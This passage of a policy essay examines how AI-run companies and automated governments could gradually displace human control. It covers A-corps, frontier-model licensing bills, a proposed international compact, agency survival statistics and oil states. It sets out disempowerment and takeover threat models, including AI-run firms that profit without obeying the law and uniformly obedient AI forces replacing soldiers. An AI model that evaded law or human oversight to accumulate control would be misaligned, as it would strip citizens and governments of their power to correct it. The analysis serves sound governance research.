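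An A-corp could also lose its money if it broke the law. Under the proposal, this risk is supposed to discipline the AI systems inside the company, which would need its money and computing power to achieve their goals. They would try to exclude other agents that might waste its assets, and badly governed A-corps would go bankrupt. The proposal therefore relies on selection among companies to produce well-organized ones. But bankruptcy is a slow and crude signal, as Branwen argues, and successful A-corps might be good at making money but not at obeying the law.

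One objection to A-corps is that they would speed up gradual disempowerment. According to the proposal, they should be compared with what would happen without them. AI will take over much of the work in any case, and without A-corps the profits may go mainly to a few AI developers. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who lost their jobs, or to everyone. Voters could also ban AI from critical sectors, let an A-corp grow only if it had a good record, or require developers to train their models in different ways so that the models don't all share the same goals.

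A registry would be useful even to people who want to restrict AI-run firms, since a government can't limit or tax those firms without knowing which they are. The reply is weaker on whether governments would use these powers. Profitable A-corps would have a lot to lose from regulation and plenty of money to fight it, while each voter would lose only a little from a weak rule. Guilds kept their privileges under similar conditions for centuries. Voters' leverage may also shrink, as Kulveit and colleagues expect. The proposal's limits would therefore be safer if they took effect before A-corps became rich, as part of the law that created A-corps.

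### Proposals to slow or license frontier AI

Governments could instead regulate the most capable models, often called frontier models, on which AI-run firms would depend. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI once openly supported licensing for powerful models, but the US government later turned against regulation and opposed the states' attempts at it. Interest in regulation returned in 2026, and Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, links this change to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced that April.

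The first major attempt was the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages. Bullock judged it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far but harmful overall, because it would have overridden so many state laws. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced a narrower bill on July 23. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the narrower bill, it would still have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures.

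*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three major proposals that were before Congress by early December, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Main differences |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
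| MONITOR Act | Requires government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for harm that their models unintentionally cause to others, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Regulating models has a large practical advantage over regulating the firms that use them, because there are far fewer developers to oversee. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers, whereas millions of companies could hand their management to AI. But its comments on an earlier blueprint for testing models before release note that such a requirement can be enforced only to the extent that the agency has the staff and tools to keep up with every new model. An agency that falls behind must either delay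 releases or approve models it hasn't properly examined. The institute also asks whether the government should do the testing itself, which could be faster and more independent than developing a private industry of assessors.

Slower progress in AI would help human-governed organizations mainly by giving them more time. In the simple model of displacement, if AI-run firms start out growing 100 percentage points a year faster, human-governed organizations have to halve that advantage every 3.2 years. If slower progress cut the initial advantage to 50 points, they would have 6.4 years for each halving. The effect might be smaller, because AI-run firms could keep improving by using existing models better. Slower progress would also delay any benefits that new models bring to medicine and science, and human-governed organizations might waste the extra years.

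Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. At the faster rate in the model, AI-run firms go from 1% of a market to half in 4.6 years, so the delay would take up about a third of that time.

A model license would also not restrict who runs the companies that use the model. A lender could put a licensed, well-behaved AI in charge of every decision. The proposals in Congress are aimed mainly at dangerous models, and a model that meets their safety standards can still be very good at running a company.

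### An international agreement on human control

National limits on AI face the same difficulty as a town's ban on ribbon looms. On November 30, 2026, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand*, from the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026), in Business Quarter, reports that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee called for a bill in September.

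The argument for starting with an international agreement is that no country wants to restrict its own companies while foreign competitors gain customers. If all the large economies kept people in charge of banks and power grids, none would lose business to the others by doing so. An agreement could also set a common test of human control, so that a firm couldn't pass a weak test in one country and then sell everywhere.

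But a principle that everyone can sign may be too vague to change what companies do, and governments can use the wait for a treaty as an excuse to pass no law at home. Agreements among many governments are also fragile. If each of 20 governments had an independent 5% chance of abandoning the rules in a given year, there would be a 64% chance of at least one doing so in the first year. The damage from one departure would depend on whether the other countries let that country's AI-run firms serve their citizens. They could fairly easily refuse licenses to foreign AI-run banks, but keeping out AI-run design studios or software companies would be much harder, because their work arrives over the internet and looks the same whether humans or AIs made the decisions.

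## Governments and other institutions that rarely fail

Governments make the laws that protect human-governed organizations, and they don't compete for customers as banks and breweries do. But this doesn't guarantee that people will keep control of the state if AI-run companies take over most markets. Politicians close agencies, some kinds of government have replaced others, and a public body can hand its decisions to AI without any rival forcing it to.

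### Agencies that end and work that continues

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman compared the US federal agencies of 1923 with those of 1973. Of the 175 agencies in existence in 1923, 27 had ended by 1973, or about 15%, a hazard rate of 0.3% a year.

Lewis objects in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) that this method hides short-lived agencies. One that opened in 1930 and closed in 1950 would appear in neither of the years being compared. Lewis instead followed 426 agencies that the government created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 had ended by 1997. That is 59%, the figure given in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, although Lewis's article prints 62%. Boin, Kofman and colleagues found a lower rate in *Does organizational adaptation really matter?* (2016). Of the 142 independent agencies they studied,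 which sit outside the cabinet departments, 74 ended between 1933 and 2011.

| Group | Share ending each year | Half-life at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies that existed in 1923 (Kaufman) | 0.3% | About 200 years |
| Independent agencies, 1933–2011 (Boin and colleagues) | 1.5% | 46 years |
| Agencies created in 1946–1997 (Lewis) | 3.8% | 18 years |
| Listed North American companies | 6.6% | 10.5 years |

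The rate depends partly on what counts as an ending. In 1949 the National Archives moved into another agency and took a slightly different name. Lewis treats the result as a new agency, but *Explaining the survival of public organizations* (van Witteloostuijn, Boin and colleagues, 2018) treats it as the same organization because it kept its leader, staff and building.

Government agencies fairly clearly end much more often than the functions they perform. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to carry out the remaining functions. Glor (2013), a review of earlier studies, found higher average mortality rates for organizations in the US federal government than for private ones. The table shows the opposite, so the ranking depends on which organizations and definitions researchers choose.

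Politicians, not customers, decide which agencies survive. Lewis found that an agency's risk of being closed rose by about 67% when a different party held the presidency than when the agency was created. Agencies Congress created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. Age also matters. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, argue that politicians close an agency only after they have learned what it does, so its first years are fairly safe. In the simplest model that van Witteloostuijn and colleagues report, the risk was more than three times as high between the ages of three and nine as before or after.

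Agencies do compete with one another for budgets and political support, so an AI-run rival to a public agency would have to win over the politicians who pay for the service, even if the public already preferred it. Van Witteloostuijn and colleagues found a U-shaped relationship between the number of independent agencies and an agency's risk of ending. The risk fell as the number rose to 66, and beyond that a 10% increase in the number raised the risk by about 19%.

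Government agencies have a reason to move slowly. Boin and colleagues found that an agency that rewrote its mission a year before Congress passed a law affecting it was about seven times as likely to end, while one that did so two years after such a law was almost 90% less likely to end. They found no significant benefit from never changing. An agency already in political trouble may rewrite its mission to save itself, so the danger could have caused the early change instead of resulting from it. Still, an official who hands decisions to AI before legislators ask for it probably takes a bigger risk than one who waits.

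### How sovereign states replaced city leagues

Whole states end less often than agencies. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) applied survival analysis to premodern states in *The vulnerability of aging states* and found that the risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then leveled off. The study covered 324 states, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. According to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), a second database of 291 states gave similar results, although an earlier study of 42 empires had found that age did not affect the risk.

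If states last 200 years on average, about 0.5% of them end each year. But these data count anything from a new ruling elite to the loss of government and written records as an ending. The figures measure how long states last, not how often one form of government replaces another.

Spruyt (1994) examines one such replacement in *Institutional Selection in International Relations*. Around 1300, sovereign states such as France, city-states such as Venice, and leagues of trading towns all drew wealth from Europe's long-distance trade. The Hanseatic League had 160 to 200 member towns, but no sovereign and no borders. By about 1650, sovereign states had largely displaced city-states and leagues. Money alone can't explain this, because Venice's revenue was about 60% higher than France's in the mid-15th century.

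Spruyt attributes the result partly to better organization. French kings reduced the number of mints from about 300 to 30 by the early 14th century, while the Hansa's towns never agreed on a common currency or common weights. Sovereign states also found one another easier to deal with than leagues. When English negotiators asked for a list of the Hansa's members to learn which ships could claim its privileges, the league refused. At the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, the princes wouldn't recognize the league, but they accepted Bremen, Hamburg and Lübeck as individual cities. Meanwhile, towns left the league for the protection of territorial rulers, and German princes copied the administrative methods of larger states.

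The Hansa declined slowly, and no single military defeat ended it. Italy's city-states lasted even longer, formally until Napoleon, which Spruyt attributes to their having borders and being able to make binding agreements. Shifting trade routes and migrating herring may also have contributed to the Hansa's decline, so his explanation may be incomplete.

Governments could use recognition to protect human rule, for instance by signing treaties only with states where a person is answerable for keeping them. But recognition could also favor AI-run governments if these kept their promises more reliably than elected governments, which often change policy after an election. Copying AI-run governments could undermine human rule in a different way. The German princes kept their thrones while they changed how they governed, and a cabinet could likewise keep its ministers while AI took over their decisions.

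### Keeping the name and losing the work

The US Postal Service dates from 1789 and is the oldest agency in van Witteloostuijn and colleagues' data. It still delivers letters across the country, but it handles less than half as much first-class mail as in 2001, because people now send email and pay bills online. This decline doesn't appear in a survival analysis, because nobody abolished the agency.

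A government can also pay a contractor, which may be AI-run, to do an agency's work, or the agency can keep the work and let AI make the decisions. Suppose that each year 1.5% of agencies close and the rest give AI 10% of the decisions people still make. After 20 years, 74% of the agencies remain, but people make only 12% of the decisions in them.

Governments are adopting AI quickly. The US Government Accountability Office reported in July 2025 that 11 federal agencies had listed 571 uses of AI in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. Like the surveys of firms, these counts don't show how much authority the agencies gave to AI.

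People who work in courts have adopted AI faster than their employers have written rules for it. UNESCO surveyed judges, prosecutors, lawyers and court staff in 96 countries and reported in 2024 that 44% had used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work. Only 9% said their organization had issued guidelines or provided training. The survey had 563 respondents, who may have been unusually interested in AI.

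In September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement, but the official decree made Rama responsible for Diella. Whether people still govern procurement depends on who evaluates the bids and whether officials can override Diella.

An Australian case shows how much harm automation can do before people reverse it. From 2015, the government's "Robodebt" scheme looked for welfare recipients who had underreported their earnings. Staff had previously checked many such cases by hand, but the scheme used a simple program, not AI, that spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and was unemployed for the other six appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the ones spent on benefits. The scheme unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from some 433,000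 people before the government abandoned the method in 2019.

Australians could stop Robodebt because lawyers, journalists and judges outside the agency understood the error. Stopping it still took about four years, even though the calculation could be explained in one sentence. An AI that weighed hundreds of facts about each person would be much harder to challenge.

### What states need from their citizens

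People might still control a heavily automated state if it had good reasons to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens today in large part because they need them to pay taxes, run the administration and serve in the army. This gives states an interest in schools and in a population that cooperates. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the countries became democracies within two generations.

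AI could remove a state's financial interest in educating its citizens. In a hypothetical case, a child's schooling costs the state $150,000 and raises the taxes that person later pays by $10,000 a year for 40 years, so the state gets back $400,000. If AI does most of the work and the schooling adds only $1,000 a year in taxes, the state gets back $40,000, less than it spent. It may still pay for schools because voters want them or because officials think it right.

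The argument also applies to the use of force. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police and the army, and they can refuse orders. If 1,000 officers each have an independent 1% chance of refusing to fire on a crowd, about ten will refuse, and others may follow them. If the government sends 1,000 machines that run the same AI model, with the same 1% chance of refusal, 99 times out of 100 none will refuse. A government could train the model to reject every unlawful order, which would make it a better safeguard than the officers, but it could also train the model to obey.

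Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to adopt AI even without competition from companies, because rival states will adopt it, because it is cheaper, and because human officials sometimes challenge their leaders. Military rivalry is the closest thing states have to market competition, and it leaves a government that wants to keep people in charge the least time to adapt.

### Elections, constitutions and oil

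Elections give governments a reason to serve people they don't need. Pensioners pay less tax than workers and don't serve in the army, yet democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care, partly because so many of them vote. This is good evidence that votes have power of their own, though not conclusive, since most pensioners once worked and younger voters expect to retire too. No democracy has yet governed a population in which hardly anyone's work mattered to the state.

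Constitutions add a second barrier, since a leader who wants to cancel elections usually has to overcome courts and legislators. But Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that people could keep all these formal powers and lose the skill to use them. In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity to govern falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years if people have procedures for contesting AI decisions. These timelines follow from Sahoo's assumptions about how quickly skills decay, not from data on real governments. The survey of court staff at least suggests that AI use can outpace oversight.

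States funded by oil or minerals offer a partial test, because they need less tax from their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues mention these states in support of their argument but don't examine the evidence, which is disputed. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross studied data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. He found some support for three explanations: low taxes reduced the demand for representation, oil money paid for repression, and oil wealth didn't draw people into the kinds of jobs that elsewhere helped them press for democracy.

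Oil-rich countries may differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore followed individual countries over time, in some cases from 1800, and found no general tendency for them to become less democratic as their resource income grew. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) answered in *The Big Oil Change* that foreign companies had kept much of the profit until the 1970s. They found that oil made transitions to democracy less likely after governments took control of it. If Andersen and Ross are right, the timing supports Kulveit and colleagues, because the effect appeared once the state received the money.

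Norway is the usual counterexample. It was a democracy long before it found North Sea oil in 1969, and it has saved much of the revenue for later generations. But Norwegians still pay high taxes, do most of the country's work and serve as conscripts, so the state has continued to depend on them.

Qatar is closer to the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Its citizens pay no personal income tax, and foreigners do most of the work. The state gives citizens generous services and well-paid public jobs but little political power, which resembles relative disempowerment. Qatar also exposes a weakness in the argument, because a state's need for people protects them only if they can withhold what it needs. Its economy depends heavily on foreign workers, yet they have fewer rights than citizens, since employers can replace them and the state can deport them.

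The evidence from oil states suggests that independent revenue helps autocrats stay in power. It is much weaker evidence that an established democracy would collapse once it no longer needed its citizens' taxes. But AI could weaken citizens' position more than oil did, because it could also replace soldiers, judges and clerks, which oil never has.

### Slow procedures and late rules

Public bodies change slowly, which can keep people in charge. If the law requires a judge to decide a case, a minister who wants AI to do it must first change the law. Sahoo recommends keeping some of this slowness on purpose. Major decisions would require human deliberation even when an AI could decide faster, because people lose the ability to govern if they don't practice. Long-term planning would have its own budget, which a government could cut only with a supermajority.

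A slow government office harms the people waiting for its decisions. If a benefits office receives 10,000 claims a month and its staff can decide 9,000, then 12,000 people will be waiting after a year. The office has no competitor, but complaints put pressure on its managers much as lost customers would. Either hiring more staff or using AI would clear the backlog, and the choice depends largely on the office's budget.

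Legislatures are also slow to write protective rules. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law, from April 2021 to August 2024, and ChatGPT was released in the meantime. At the faster rate in the simple displacement model, AI-run firms would grow from 1% to about 20% of a market over the same period.

Governments' slowness to change their rules protects whatever arrangement is already in place. Delay helps keep a person making decisions if the law already requires one. But if no law covers the use of AI, delay lets that use spread until the agency has dismissed the staff who could do the work without it. Many courts are in both situations, because an old rule requires a judge to sign the ruling but no rule governs how much of it an AI may write.
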